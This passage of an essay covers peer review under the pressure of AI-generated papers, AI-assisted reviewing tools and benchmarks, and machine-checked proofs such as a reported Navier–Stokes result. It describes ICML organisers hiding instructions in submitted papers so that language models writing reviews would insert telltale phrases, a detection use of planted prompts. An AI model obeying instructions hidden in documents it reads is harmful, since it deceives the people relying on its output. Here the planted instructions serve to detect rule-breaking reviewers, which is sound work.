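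Newer papers have similar problems. *What We Learned from Trying to Reproduce Psychological Science* (Brodeur, Abdul Baki and Fazio, 2026) covers 64 articles that the journal *Psychological Science* published in 2024 and 2025. Independent teams could fully reproduce 58.2% of them from the authors' final dataset but only 28.4% from the raw data. The hard part was reconstructing how the authors had cleaned the data, excluded cases and built their variables. A reviewer who has only the finished paper can hardly check that work.

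A replication rate is close to what a reader wants to know, which is how likely a claim is to be right given that it passed review. But it doesn't show how much reviewers contributed, since good reviewers with poor submissions could produce the same rate as careless reviewers with better ones. Separating the two would require replicating rejected papers as well. It is also unclear how many of these failures anyone could have predicted from the text. SCORE tested three automated ways of predicting which claims would replicate, and none was consistently effective, according to the Center for Open Science's *Large-Scale Collaboration Releases New Findings on Research Credibility*.

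### AI-written papers in blind review

Developers of AI research systems have used peer review to test their products, because reviewers who don't know who wrote a paper can't mark it down for being written by a machine. Kirgis and colleagues describe the two best-known cases. Sakana's AI Scientist-v2 generates, runs and writes up experiments. Its team submitted three manuscripts to a workshop at ICLR 2025, a machine-learning conference. One scored above the acceptance threshold, and the team withdrew it, as agreed beforehand. The second case is a paper produced by Intology's system Zochi, which Intology says the language-research conference ACL accepted for its main proceedings in 2025. People helped prepare that manuscript, review it internally and answer the reviewers.

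The ACL result is more impressive because main conferences usually have a higher bar than workshops, but it also involved more human help. Both cases show that by early 2025 AI systems could write papers that specialists took seriously. They are much weaker evidence about whether the findings were correct. Reviewers in a NeurIPS-style process partly judge interest and clarity, which language models are good at supplying, and a second committee might have decided differently.

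An acceptance is even weaker evidence of quality if the developer doesn't disclose its rejections. Suppose a developer submits ten papers that are each about as good as the average paper NeurIPS rejected in 2021. If each has a 14.9% chance of acceptance, the chance that at least one gets in is about 80%. The number of AI Scientist-v2 submissions is public, and one acceptance in three is more informative than one out of an unknown number. Even a full count of submissions leaves out any drafts the developer discarded first. This is one reason Kirgis and colleagues preferred shadow evaluations, in which researchers grade an agent's work on the same questions they studied in their own unpublished papers.

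### Invented references and AI-written reviews

Reviewing was under strain before language models could write papers. Porsdam Mann and colleagues report that at five Elsevier journals, the share of invited reviewers who agreed to review fell from 43.6% in 2010 to 30.9% in 2017. Conference submissions have grown since then. NeurIPS received 9,467 in 2020 and 21,575 in 2025. *Can AI Help Fix Peer Review Instead of Breaking It?* (Verma, 2026) reports that the 2026 conference of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI) received nearly 29,000, about twice as many as the year before.

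Some of the growth in other fields appears to come from mass-produced papers. Comerford, an economist at the University of Stirling, points to health studies that link a single factor, such as eating eggs, to a single outcome, such as dementia. Databases listed about four such papers a year from 2014 to 2021 and 190 in the first ten months of 2024. The papers use large public datasets in which some correlations are bound to appear by chance, so this is the problem of undisclosed attempts on a large scale.

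Invented references give a rough idea of how closely reviewers read. The Decoder's *Over 100 fake citations slip through peer review at top AI conference* reports that GPTZero searched 4,841 of the 5,290 papers that NeurIPS accepted in 2025 and confirmed at least 100 invented citations in 51 of them. One paper cited a work by "John Doe and Jane Smith", and another contained 15 fabrications. GPTZero sells a citation checker, so it had a reason to publicise the result. The affected papers are only about 1% of those it searched, and a paper with a false reference may still have a sound result. But at least three reviewers had read each paper, and a false reference is among the easiest errors to verify, so reviewers probably overlook harder errors too.

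Reviewers have also handed their own work to language models. Ma cites an estimate of 21% for one conference. The International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML) requires authors to review other submissions and banned the use of AI for this. For its 2026 meeting, the organisers hid instructions in the papers for any language model to put certain phrases in its review. They caught about 2% of authors and rejected those authors' own papers, according to Semafor's *AI conference rejects papers over AI use*. These instructions would have missed anyone who rewrote the output or didn't give the model the file, so the true rate of rule-breaking was probably higher.

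An AI-written review can hide the fact that no person read the paper, even if the review itself is good. The Decoder describes authors who withdrew a paper from ICLR 2026 in protest, complaining that reviewers had used AI tools and faulted them for omitting experiments that were in the text. An editor with three reviews may have one from a person and two from the same model, with correlated errors.

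Publishers and conferences have responded with a patchwork of rules:

- arXiv's requirement of prior peer review for computer-science surveys protects its moderators but sends more work to reviewers.
- AISTATS, a conference on AI and statistics, forbids its 2026 reviewers to share a manuscript with a language-model service, on grounds of confidentiality.
- CoRL, a robotics conference, allows AI tools but requires reviewers to disclose which ones they used and why. CoRL's *Instruction for reviews* also obliges authors to disclose any significant use in research ideas or writing.
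- NeurIPS and ICLR both treat invented citations as grounds for rejection or retraction.
- Some journals, Comerford reports, require authors who use the popular health datasets to cite all similar published analyses and to disclose how they used AI.

Only the last of these does much about hidden attempts, because it shows how many people have searched the same data. The others mostly concern honesty and confidentiality, and a reviewer who follows them all can still miss six of nine major errors. NeurIPS (2026) is running an experiment on how reviewers use language models and how this affects their reviews.

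### Peer review as one filter among several

Defenders of peer review can accept nearly all of these numbers and say that nobody should have expected two hours of unpaid reading to establish a claim. Review is meant to remove weak work with little effort and improve what remains, and there is evidence that it does both. Cortes and Lawrence found that reviewers could recognise weak papers. *Statistical Reviewers Improve Reporting in Biomedical Articles* describes a randomised trial in which adding a methods expert to the reviewers improved the final papers, according to assessors who did not know which papers such an expert had reviewed. In a *Lancet* study cited in *An overview of the peer review process in biomedical sciences*, 400 readers rated manuscripts higher after review and editing.

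Even the disagreement between committees has a use. If every committee made the same mistakes, a sound but unfashionable paper could never be published. Because committees differ, researchers can submit a rejected paper elsewhere, as they did with those 680 papers, although they can do the same with a bad paper.

The most important part of the defence is what happens after publication, when other researchers use a finding, fail to get it to work, criticise it and correct it. Henderson observes in *Social Science Has a Replication Problem* (WSJ Free Expression) that people know many studies don't replicate only because of other studies. On this view, SCORE is an example of science correcting itself. Peer review also makes someone answerable at each stage, since authors put their names to the paper and an editor decides to publish it. Porsdam Mann and colleagues, who want more use of AI in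 reviewing, agree that these social functions would be hard to replace.

### Whether the process still works at the present volume

Peer review has coped with growth better than one might expect. NeurIPS received more than five times as many submissions in 2021 as in 2014, yet its committees disagreed no more often. AAAI tripled its programme committee to 28,000 for the 2026 conference, while submissions only doubled. The community's capacity *C* in Ma's inequality can therefore grow along with the number of papers *N*, at least if capacity is measured by the number of reviewers. However, the new reviewers may be less experienced, and the last NeurIPS experiment took place before ChatGPT existed, so it didn't measure how consistent reviewers are when some of them, and some authors, rely on language models.

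Correction after publication is much harder to scale up. SCORE took seven years to replicate claims from 164 papers, some of them published well over a decade before the results came out. NeurIPS accepts more than 30 times as many papers in one year. Computational experiments are often easier to repeat than social-science ones, so AI research may do better than this comparison suggests, but someone still has to choose to repeat them.

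Researchers retest the findings they build on, so they usually catch a false finding that visibly fails in use. An error in a paper nobody uses does little harm, so most papers arguably don't need correcting. Retesting is less reliable when a false finding causes no obvious trouble, such as an extra training step that forty teams might adopt because of one flawed run. It also doesn't help when people want a paper to cite and have no wish to test it. Comerford worries that companies will commission cheap AI-assisted studies to support health claims for their products. Such a company needs only one favourable paper to get through review and has no reason to look for errors in it.

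Responsibility is easier to maintain as the number of papers grows, because attaching a name to a paper takes little effort. ICML could punish reviewers who broke its rules because they had also submitted papers, which it could reject. But a conference can punish a fault only after someone finds it. An outside company used software to find the faulty references in the NeurIPS papers, after the conference had accepted them.

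## How well AI systems review research

A human reviewer with two hours for a paper has to choose what to look at. A language model can go through every paragraph for a dollar or less, so AI review might catch errors that busy people miss. Some AI review tools write a review as a referee would, with strengths, weaknesses and sometimes a score. Other tools split the paper into claims and test each one against the literature, the data or the paper's code. Others fall in between, for example by writing an ordinary review but running small calculations along the way.

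A model can write a convincing review without testing anything. Kong and colleagues warn that automated reviews can be coherent but lenient.

### The argument for testing claims

*Preventing the Collapse of Peer Review Requires Verification-First AI* (You, Cao and Gurevych, 2026) argues that developers should not train AI reviewers to match human reviews or scores. Those reviewers had little time to verify anything, so a model that predicts their scores perfectly also reproduces what they overlooked. If a paper reports a gain of 0.5% on ImageNet, a standard image-recognition test, a model trained to imitate reviewers might praise the novelty and complain about missing citations. A system designed to verify claims would instead repeat the training with different random seeds to check whether the gain exceeds the random variation between runs.

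They support this with a simple model. Reviewers verify a share *q* of papers and score those at their true value. They judge the rest by appearances, which adds a random error, and *r* is the variance of that error divided by the variance of true value across papers. The correlation between score and true value is then

ρ = 1/√(1 + (1 − *q*)²*r*)

If *r* is 4 and reviewers can verify half of the papers (*q* = 0.5), the correlation is 0.71. If AI doubles the number of papers while reviewers' capacity stays the same, *q* falls to 0.25 and the correlation to 0.55. The formula in effect gives every paper a blend of the two kinds of judgement. If reviewers instead either verify a paper or don't, the correlations are 0.58 and 0.50. A tool that runs tests raises *q*, but one that imitates scores doesn't change it.

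In the model, authors divide their effort between sound work and polish that makes their claims look good. Polish benefits them only when nobody verifies the claims. If an hour of polish benefits a purely self-interested author more than even the first hour of sound work, that author does no sound work. AI writing tools make polish easier, and a field can reach this point while its published record still looks healthy.

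You et al. discuss two opposing views. One is that past reviews are the best training data available, because nobody can observe the truth at review time. The other is that AI should stay out of reviewing because of confidentiality and hidden bias. You et al. take both seriously but think human reviewing capacity cannot keep up, and they call the collapse of peer review a "mathematical inevitability". That is too strong, since it assumes that capacity stays fixed, and conferences have recruited many more reviewers. The weaker conclusion, that AI should verify research rather than add more opinions, seems right to the extent that automated verification works.

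### How FactReview tests a paper

Yue, Ouyang and colleagues (2026), in *FactReview*, describe a system of the second kind. It works through a paper in stages:

1. A language model lists every claim that the authors state explicitly and that someone could verify on its own. It splits compound claims, and the system confirms that the source text of each one really appears in the paper. Other checks at this stage look for unclear writing, unreadable figures and references that match no known publication.
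2. Four agents gather evidence. One searches for earlier work that undermines a claim of novelty and checks whether cited papers support the sentences that cite them. Another redoes the derivations. A third compares the authors' code with the method they describe, and the last checks whether the experiments are fair and sufficient.
3. Where only a run can settle a claim, an agent executes the authors' code. It may repair broken dependencies or file paths up to three times, but it may not change the experiment. The result counts as evidence only if the dataset, the metric and the model all match those in the claim.
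4. Each claim receives a status: Supported, Flawed, Questioned (the authors might be able to answer the doubt) or Unverified. A language model judges each piece of evidence, and an ordinary program then assigns the status by fixed rules. By default, at least two-thirds of the checks that apply to a claim must find sufficient support before the program can label it Supported.

FactReview does not recommend whether to accept or reject a paper. One paper claimed that users could control computer-generated city scenes with text. FactReview ran the code with the instructions "university campus" and "industrial district" and found that the program passed identical descriptions to the renderer both times. It labelled the claim Questioned, whereas a single call to a language model had labelled it Supported.

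Yue and colleagues tested FactReview on 300 papers in which annotators had judged individual claims. The comparison systems included two general-purpose coding agents, OpenAI's Codex and Anthropic's Claude Code, which received the same verification instructions. If a label of Supported counts as a pass, the earlier odds formula gives the factors in the last column.

| System | Sound claims labelled Supported | Problem claims labelled Supported | Factor by which a pass raises the odds |
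|---|---|---|---|
| One model call | 76.8% | 29.6% | 2.6 |
| Claude Code | 80.4% | 16.8% | 4.8 |
| Codex | 81.7% | 15.3% | 5.3 |
| FactReview | 77.6% | 6.8% | 11.4 |

The source of the claim still matters. Leaving aside claims that the annotators could not verify, 98% of the claims that FactReview labelled Supported in papers accepted by ICLR were sound, compared with 87% in AI-generated papers. Most of that gap arises because the AI-generated papers had more problem claims to begin with. (Annotators chose many of the claims because someone had raised a concern about them, so these figures don't show how often such papers are wrong in general.)

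Running code contributed less to these results than searching the literature. Only 28 of the 300 papers had a code repository. After repairs, 14 of those completed at least one experiment, and only eight gave a result that matched a claim closely enough to use. Without the literature search, the share of problem claims that FactReview detected fell by 14.6 percentage points. Assigning statuses by fixed rules also mattered a lot. When a language model assigned them instead, using the same evidence and rules, it labelled 12.4% of problem claims Supported, up from 6.8%. That change removes about two-thirds of FactReview's lead over Codex, which fits the warning about leniency.

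FactReview's developers ran this evaluation, and the annotators started from a list of claims that its software had extracted, which probably favours it. The annotators also had to make judgement calls, and two of them, working separately on 500 claims, agreed on the status of 83%.

### Planted errors

Researchers have also tested AI reviewers with planted errors, as they did human reviewers. For *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?*, Litvak (2026) put ten errors into each of ten open-access psychology papers, choosing from a list of 62 types that ranged from statistical mistakes to unjustified causal claims. The models found the first set too easily, so Litvak made the errors subtler, partly by deleting information that a reader would need, such as the sentence explaining how one paper's main measure was calculated. Litvak then ran the papers through general models from OpenAI, Anthropic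 and Google, and two commercial review tools, Refine and Reviewer3.

| System | Errors caught, of 100 | Comments on the ten papers |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5, high reasoning | 71 | 512 |
| GPT-5.5, no reasoning | 66 | 704 |
| GPT-5.4, no reasoning | 60 | 421 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 60 | 356 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 59 | 310 |
| Refine | 57 | 305 |
| GPT-5.4, high reasoning | 56 | 278 |
| Claude Opus 4.8, thinking | 52 | 227 |
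| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 42 | 203 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 36 | 200 |
| Reviewer3 | 30 | 125 |

Together, the systems caught 93 of the 100 errors. Refine caught the most errors that the best model missed, but it cost about $8.77 per error caught, compared with four cents for GPT-5.5. Small differences in the ranking mean little with only 100 errors, and developers have since updated several of these products.

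*Benchmarking Agentic Review Systems* (Nguyen, Hao and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar result over a much wider range of subjects, from econometrics to genomics. The best configuration used GPT-5.5 with OpenAIReview, an open-source tool that reads a paper passage by passage while keeping a running summary, and caught 71.6% of the planted errors. GPT-5.5 with a single prompt caught 59.8%, so most of the performance came from the model, and the tool added about 12 points. Pooling six models under OpenAIReview raised the share of errors caught to 83.3%.

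The best configuration caught 85% of flaws in experimental design or analysis and 83% of false claims, but only 47% of small edits to the mathematics, such as a flipped sign or a changed index. People might expect software to be best at catching these edits. A proof assistant would reject many of them if someone had formalised the argument.

These scores are not directly comparable with the quarter to a third of planted errors that medical reviewers found, because those reviewers read different papers with different errors and had less reason to list every fault they noticed.

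### Errors that every system misses

Pooling helps only as far as the systems miss different errors. Litvak's table allows a rough test of this. If the eleven listed systems missed errors independently, the chance that a given error escaped all of them would be the product of their miss rates:

0.29 × 0.34 × 0.40 × 0.40 × 0.41 × 0.43 × 0.44 × 0.48 × 0.58 × 0.64 × 0.70 ≈ 0.00015

For 100 errors, that gives an expected 0.015 errors that every system misses, or about one per 65 runs of the benchmark. In fact, every system missed the same seven errors.

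Shared blind spots don't explain the whole gap. Some entries are the same model with different settings, and Litvak found that rerunning a model turned up nothing new. If we keep only the best entry from each of the three model developers and the two commercial tools, and assume they miss errors independently, we would expect all of them to miss about two errors, which is still fewer than seven. The errors also differ in difficulty. If 93 of them had been easy and seven impossible to notice from the text, even reviewers with nothing in common would all have missed the seven. Giving the same ten papers to human experts would help separate these explanations, but Litvak's benchmark had no human reviewers.

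All seven missed errors were omissions. In one paper, Litvak had deleted the preregistration details and a statement that the authors had reported all measures, manipulations and exclusions. Without these, readers can't rule out that the authors tried many analyses and reported only the best, yet no system raised the issue. Litvak thinks a careful reviewer would have. The misses suggest that the systems share a weakness, and Litvak cites another benchmark in which models did badly at spotting deleted text even when given the original. But many honest papers lack such a statement, so failing to mention its absence isn't clearly a mistake. The weakness would be especially serious in a safety case, where the most important fact may be a test that the developer left out.

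The same calculation predicts that 0.7% of errors would escape all six of the models that Nguyen and colleagues pooled, but 16.7% did. The models come from six different developers, so duplicate entries can't explain the gap, but faulty test items might explain some of it. When the team checked 40 of its planted errors by hand, it judged 33 valid, two not really errors and five ambiguous. A reviewer is right not to flag a non-error, and the doubtful share of that sample, 17.5%, is about as large as the share of errors that every model missed.

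Both benchmarks have other limits. Language models did the scoring in both, and Litvak spot-checked only a few of those judgements and did not verify all 100 errors by hand. Natural errors may also differ from planted ones in kind or frequency. Nguyen and colleagues used a language model to write their errors, and they warn that other language models may detect such errors easily. If so, their catch rates are too high.

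### Whether the objections are right

Litvak did not measure false alarms. GPT-5.5 with high reasoning made about 51 comments per paper and caught about seven of the ten planted errors. An unknown number of its other comments will also be true, because the original papers had faults of their own. The systems that caught more errors also tended to comment more. The eleven systems' pooled reviews contained about 364 comments per paper, many presumably duplicates, and someone has to sort through these to find the nine planted errors they caught. A tool that objects to every paper never produces a clean review that could count as evidence that a paper is sound.

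To measure precision, people have to judge the comments. Yue and colleagues had ten master's and doctoral students with reviewing experience examine findings that FactReview and Codex had made but human reviewers had not. After inspecting the manuscript and the evidence, the students accepted 84.6% of these findings from FactReview and 72.9% from Codex. They rejected or left unresolved about one in six of FactReview's. Senior specialists might have been stricter, or might have recognised good points that the students rejected.

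Nguyen and colleagues put OpenAIReview online, running on Claude Opus 4.6, and let users vote on its comments. Users liked 407 and disliked 283. A language model, with some manual checks, sorted the disliked comments by likely reason: 38.5% raised a problem that did not exist, 17.3% were trivial, 15.2% demanded unreasonable detail, and 22.3% were correct points that the author had apparently dismissed. Users voted on only 2.5% of the comments they saw, so these figures can't give a false-alarm rate. They do suggest that unfounded objections bother users more in practice than missed errors do, probably because users can't see the errors the system missed.

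### Acceptance decisions and citations

Nguyen and colleagues also asked whether AI reviewers respond to the overall quality of a paper. They paired strong and weak papers submitted to ICLR and NeurIPS in 2021 and 2022, then measured the fraction of pairs in which the weak paper drew more comments, which would be 0.5 by chance.

| How the papers were sorted | Strong papers | Weak papers | Score of OpenAIReview with GPT-5.5 |
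|---|---|---|---|
| Citations | Most cited per year | Rejected and never published elsewhere | 0.87 |
| Conference decision | Accepted and highlighted | Rejected | 0.66 |
| Reviewers' scores | Highest average | Lowest average | 0.94 |
| All three combined | Best overall | Worst overall | 0.84 |

The overall score was 0.83. This is fairly impressive for tools whose developers never trained them to predict acceptance, but the comparison uses papers at the extremes, and most of a conference's difficult decisions are about papers in the middle. The result for conference decisions is also uncertain, with a 95% interval from 0.40 to 0.89, which includes chance. The papers were several years old, so the models may have learned from their training data which ones became well known. As with human reviewers, tracking citations is also different from detecting errors. You et al. would add that agreement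 with past scores is the wrong goal.

AI and human reviewers also tend to comment on different things. In 70 of these papers, they commented on the same paragraph about seven times per paper. People wrote 39% of all comments but 80% of those about novelty and other paper-level concerns. The AI systems concentrated on experiments, claims and formal details. This is a reason to use both, because they are less likely to miss the same problems.

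### Trials in real reviewing

ICLR ran the most rigorous trial, but it tested only whether AI feedback improves human reviews. For the 2025 conference, Thakkar, Yuksekgonul and colleagues randomly selected about half of nearly 45,000 reviews for AI feedback (*Can LLM feedback enhance review quality?*, 2025). The system, built on Claude Sonnet 3.5, pointed out vague comments, unprofessional remarks and questions that the paper already answered. It did not look for new errors in the papers. Among reviewers who received feedback, 26.6% revised their reviews, compared with 9.4% of the control group. Researchers who compared the versions blind found the revised reviews clearer and more informative. The trial shows that AI can improve how reviewers write, but it did not measure whether they caught more errors.

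AAAI went further for its 2026 conference and gave each of 22,977 papers one clearly labelled AI review alongside at least two human ones. *AI-Assisted Peer Review at Scale* (Biswas, Schoepp and colleagues, 2026) reports that the system produced all the AI reviews in less than a day, at under $1 per paper, with computing credits donated by OpenAI. The system examined each paper in five stages, ran code to check calculations, searched for related work and then criticised its own draft. It gave no score, and the conference did not replace any human reviewer.

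Authors and committee members rated AI and human reviews on the same questions, which makes this one of the few fair comparisons between the two. On a scale from −2 to 2, the AI reviews scored 0.67 higher than the human ones for identifying technical errors and 0.48 higher for thoroughness. Respondents rated them worse on three of the nine questions, finding them more likely to dwell on minor issues, contain technical errors and make unhelpful suggestions. Among committee members, 46.6% thought the AI review had found something a human would have struggled to catch, and 49.4% thought it had missed something a human would probably have caught. Only 13.8% said it had changed their evaluation of the paper.

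These are opinions from volunteers who knew which review came from a machine, and authors were more enthusiastic than committee members. Every paper received an AI review, so there was no control group to show whether the reviews improved decisions. Biswas and colleagues therefore ran the system on 783 papers with one planted fault each. The system found 64% of the faults, compared with 43% for a single prompt. For faults in how a paper presented its significance, the stage that checks for them found 53%, but the finished review mentioned only 45%, so the system dropped some correct objections when it wrote the review.

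FactReview's developers had ten students review 36 papers with and without AI reports. Each paper received one review written without a report, one written with a report from Codex and one written with a report from FactReview, each by a different student.

| Help available | Known issues found per paper | Minutes per review |
|---|---|---|
| None | 5.6 | 95.6 |
| Codex report | 7.1 | 33.7 |
| FactReview report | 9.4 | 24.8 |

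This comparison uses the same task and measure, and the gain is large. However, the reviewers got credit for issues they took from the report, and the list of known issues came from the same annotated claims as before. A reviewer who copied FactReview's findings in 25 minutes would score well without reading the paper closely. Such a review might still help the authors, but it shouldn't count as a human check independent of the automated one.

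Marginal Revolution's *Is AI currently helping economic research?* (2026) reports that several of the top five economics journals are experimenting with Refine, an AI tool that reviews papers. Ben Golub, one of its creators, says it finds problems in at least a third of papers that referees at top journals had already reviewed. Golub has a stake in the product, and a "problem" could be anything from a mislabelled variable to a false theorem, so this figure does not show how many conclusions were wrong.

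The American Economic Association's *Member Announcement* limits Refine to papers that editors have invited authors to revise, or are seriously considering for revision. The association will use it only as a technical check, not to judge a paper's importance or screen submissions in bulk. This seems sensible for a tool with an unknown false-alarm rate, because an author who is already revising can answer a mistaken objection, while a paper wrongly screened out may never reach a referee. The association's main journal, the American Economic Review, still expects reviewers' reports to reflect their own careful reading, and reviewers must tell the editor about any use of AI.

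## Machine-checked proofs and whether anyone must understand them

AI reviewers often miss small errors in mathematical formulas, but proof assistants such as Lean reject any formalised argument that contains an invalid step, whether a professor or a language model wrote it. Mathematicians can now be confident that a proof is correct before anyone understands it.

### How a proof assistant checks a proof

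In Lean, a proof is an object that a program can inspect. For instance, a proof of "P implies Q" is a function that turns any proof of P into a proof of Q. Applying that function to a proof of P gives a proof of Q, and to check this step, Lean only has to confirm that the function accepts proofs of P. A research-level proof consists of a huge number of steps of about this size.

Mathematicians working in Lean use search programs called tactics to fill in routine steps, and language models now write much of the code. These tools don't have to be reliable, because Lean expands their output into a fully detailed proof and sends it to the kernel, a comparatively small program that checks it against fixed rules. If a bug in a tactic or a mistake by a model makes the proof invalid, the kernel rejects it.

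This also means that undisclosed attempts matter much less than with a fallible reviewer, because the kernel rejects the same invalid step every time. In the earlier formula, *d* is close to 1. The false-alarm rate *f* can be high, since Lean also rejects a sound argument until someone supplies every detail. A failure to compile is therefore weak evidence that a theorem is false.

Supplying those details used to be so much work that few people tried. Cook (2026) writes in *The part of Navier-Stokes no one is talking about* that it was "excruciatingly tedious" until very recently. Language models have changed this work faster than they have changed most of mathematics.

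### What a reader still has to trust

Someone who relies on a checked proof still relies on four things.

- **The formal statement.** The kernel confirms the theorem as written in Lean. A person has to confirm that it says what mathematicians meant.
- **The definitions.** The statement uses words such as "prime" or "smooth", which the code defines elsewhere, often in terms of further definitions. Thousands of people use the definitions in Lean's main library, so they have had many chances to notice mistakes. Definitions written for one project may have had hardly any readers.
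- **The axioms.** Lean's users normally accept three. An author can add others, and a contradictory one would make it possible to prove anything. Lean also has a placeholder, "sorry", that stands in for a missing proof, and a file that contains it still compiles, with a warning. A single command lists every axiom that a theorem depends on, including this placeholder.
- **The kernel.** Developers have found and fixed bugs in the kernels of proof assistants. Users can guard against the rest by running a second checker that other people wrote.

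NPR's *AI solved one of math's hardest problems. Humanity learned nothing (so far)* (2026) says that a proof counts as complete if its Lean code compiles. That is roughly right, provided somebody has also listed the axioms and read the statement and its definitions. Listing the axioms takes seconds, but reading the definitions takes judgement, even though this is the most clearly defined task in research.

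### A true theorem that means the wrong thing

Twin primes are primes that differ by two, such as 11 and 13. Whether there are infinitely many is a famous and very hard problem. Suppose someone states the conjecture in Lean, starting with a definition of what it means for two natural numbers to be close:

close(*p*, *q*) means (*p* − *q*)² ≤ 4

The theorem to prove is then that for every number *N* there are two different primes *p* and *q*, both greater than *N*, that are close. On paper this states the conjecture correctly. Primes greater than 2 are odd, so two different ones that are at most 2 apart are exactly 2 apart.

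In Lean, however, subtracting one natural number from another must give a natural number, so any answer that would be negative becomes 0. Lean computes 11 − 97 as 0, and the square of 0 is less than 4, so 11 and 97 count as "close". This makes the theorem easy to prove. For any *N*, Euclid's theorem gives a prime *p* greater than *N* and another prime *q* greater than *p*. Then *p* − *q* is 0, so the two are close. The kernel correctly accepts this proof because the theorem as stated is true, but the theorem amounts only to Euclid's result that there are infinitely many primes.

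Lean's designers chose this kind of subtraction deliberately, and experienced users know to switch to integers. The library has similar conventions, such as giving 1/0 the value 0 and giving a function a derivative of 0 at points where it isn't differentiable. Testing a definition on cases with known answers is a good way to catch such mistakes. Anyone who tried to prove that 11 and 97 are not close would have failed and found the problem.

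A two-line proof of a famous conjecture would make people suspect that the conjecture had been misstated, but the same flaw could go unnoticed in a long proof with hundreds of definitions. Misstated problems are also often easier than the real ones, so they can make up a larger share of the theorems proved than of the problems attempted. Suppose, with invented figures, that a company gives its agents formal statements of 1,000 open problems. Twenty are flawed in a way that makes them easy, and the agents prove all twenty, along with 49 (5%) of the other 980. Of the 69 theorems that pass the kernel, 29% are not the theorems anyone wanted, even though only 2% of the statements were flawed. The remedy is for people who had no part in the proof to read the statements, which are much shorter than the proofs.

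### The Navier–Stokes proof

The Navier–Stokes equations describe how fluids move. In 2000 the Clay Mathematics Institute offered $1 million for settling whether a smooth three-dimensional flow can break down, with speeds growing without limit in a finite time. Its official description gives four statements, and a proof of any one would settle the problem. Statements A and B say that a flow with no outside force on it always stays smooth. Statements C and D say that a flow can break down under a smooth outside force. (A and C concern unbounded space, while B and D concern a space that repeats itself periodically.)

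OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem*, published on 8 September 2026, announced a proof of C and D. According to the announcement, OpenAI heard rumours on 1 September that someone had solved two Millennium problems, and it set AI agents running on an unreleased model to work on all the open ones. The group that solved Navier–Stokes had about 10,000 agents working at once and reached its proof on 5 September, about 88 hours after the first agents started. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra then spent 17 hours formalising and verifying the proof in Lean.

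At first, outsiders could not check the result, because OpenAI had described it on a call with reporters but had not yet made the proof public (Stan, 2026, *OpenAI says it solved Navier-Stokes. Nobody has seen the proof*). OpenAI then posted the paper and the Lean code, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI publishes its Navier-Stokes proof*. Outsiders could then run the check themselves without trusting the company or having access to its model.

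Here too, the formal statement has to be correct. Statement C claims that for some force there is no acceptable solution, so C would be trivially true if the definition of "acceptable" included an impossible requirement. Mathematicians seem satisfied on this point. Javier Gómez-Serrano of Brown University told NPR that the Lean code compiled as expected and that the community appeared to agree that the proof is correct. Quanta Magazine's *AI Has Solved One of Math's $1 Million Millennium Prize Problems* (2026) said on the first day that the result would be the most important mathematical proof by an AI model to date if it survived further scrutiny.

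C is also not the exact opposite of A, because a flow that breaks down under a carefully designed force might still stay smooth without one. Whether a flow can break down without any force remained an open question after the announcement, and *The Positive Defect Problem* (2026) sets out criteria for searching for such a breakdown.

#### Who deserves the credit

The day before the announcement, Tristan Buckmaster, a mathematician at New York University, released a related result with Levent Alpöge, who works at OpenAI's rival Anthropic. They proved that solutions to the Euler equations, which are the Navier–Stokes equations without viscosity, can break down under a smooth force. They used language models, including OpenAI's, to develop an approach that came from the mathematicians Diego Córdoba and Luis Martínez-Zoroa. Scientific American reports that they also verified their proof in Lean.

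Buckmaster alleged that OpenAI had learned of their progress and adopted the same method. Sebastien Bubeck, a mathematician at OpenAI, said the company had not used the pair's prompts, models or proof, Howlett reports in *OpenAI claims blockbuster math breakthrough amid swirl of controversy*. OpenAI says that neither its researchers nor its agents saw the work before its release. It says it cannot rule out that de-identified data from the pair's use of its products helped improve its models, but considers this unlikely. The dispute raises the question of whether researchers can safely use AI companies' tools on unpublished work, according to Axios' *OpenAI's historic math solution overshadowed by credit controversy* (2026).

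Lean can't settle a dispute over credit, because a proof compiles regardless of who had the ideas. The European Mathematical Society's *EMS statement on Navier–Stokes announcement* (2026) called the result a milestone but noted that its strategy closely follows one suggested by Córdoba, Martínez-Zoroa and Fan Zheng. OpenAI had already faced a similar complaint about *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science*, a set of results it released in August. Experts told Scientific American that two of the most exciting results used ideas from recent papers without properly citing them.

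#### Correct but hard to learn from

Twenty-five winners of the Fields Medal, one of the highest honours in mathematics, published a statement on 11 September decrying "misaligned goals" between AI companies and mathematicians. One of them, James Maynard of Oxford, told NPR it had been very difficult to extract any human understanding from the proof. Gómez-Serrano said the 166-page paper doesn't separate the important parts from the routine ones and needs serious rewriting before it can help the field. Buckmaster called it terribly written, but he said his own papers had been rushed out and were not well written either.

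OpenAI responded on 21 September by setting up an independent advisory group of mathematicians to help review and share new results. One member, Martin Hairer, had signed the medallists' statement. The group has no say in how fast OpenAI pursues new results.

Lei and Ren started the rewriting that Gómez-Serrano asked for almost immediately. Before the end of September, they gave what they call a readable version of the first half of the proof in *Finite-Time Blowup for Navier-Stokes with Smooth Forcing, Part I* (2026). *Finite-Time Blowup for Navier-Stokes with Smooth Forcing, Part II* (2026) covered the second half in November. Lei and Ren claim no original mathematical contribution. The two papers run to more than 280 pages, much longer than the original.

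Their account makes it possible to say roughly how the proof works:

1. It begins with a vortex that spins faster as it shrinks and that nearly satisfies the equations. The main discrepancy is a missing transfer of momentum in a ring-shaped region around the centre.
2. Rapidly oscillating pulses in that region supply the missing transfer. The vortex's shear first amplifies each pulse and viscosity then damps it, so a pulse lasts only a short time. On average, the momentum that the pulses carry cancels the discrepancy.
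3. The pulses introduce smaller errors of their own. Further rounds of corrections shrink these until what remains is a smooth outside force.
4. None of the corrections reaches the flow outside the ring, where the speed still grows without limit. If the breakdown happens at time 1, the top speed at time *t* is at least a constant times (1 − *t*)^(−(1 + δ)/2), where δ is a small positive number.

Lei and Ren also changed some steps. For instance, OpenAI's proof first matches the pulses to the leading part of the discrepancy, while theirs matches them to all of it at once. They also introduced a simpler model to explain the vortex's core. People usually can't make changes like these to an argument they don't follow, so the papers are evidence of understanding as well as a second check on correctness. By December 2026, the result had a public Lean proof and a complete account by two mathematicians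 outside OpenAI, but it could not yet have met the conditions for the prize.

### When a proof counts as accepted

The Clay Mathematics Institute's *Millennium Prize Description and Rules* (2022) sets an unusually explicit standard for accepting a proof. The institute may award a prize only if:

1. a qualifying outlet, normally a refereed mathematics publication of worldwide repute, has published the solution;
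2. at least two years have passed since then;
3. the solution has achieved general acceptance among mathematicians worldwide; and
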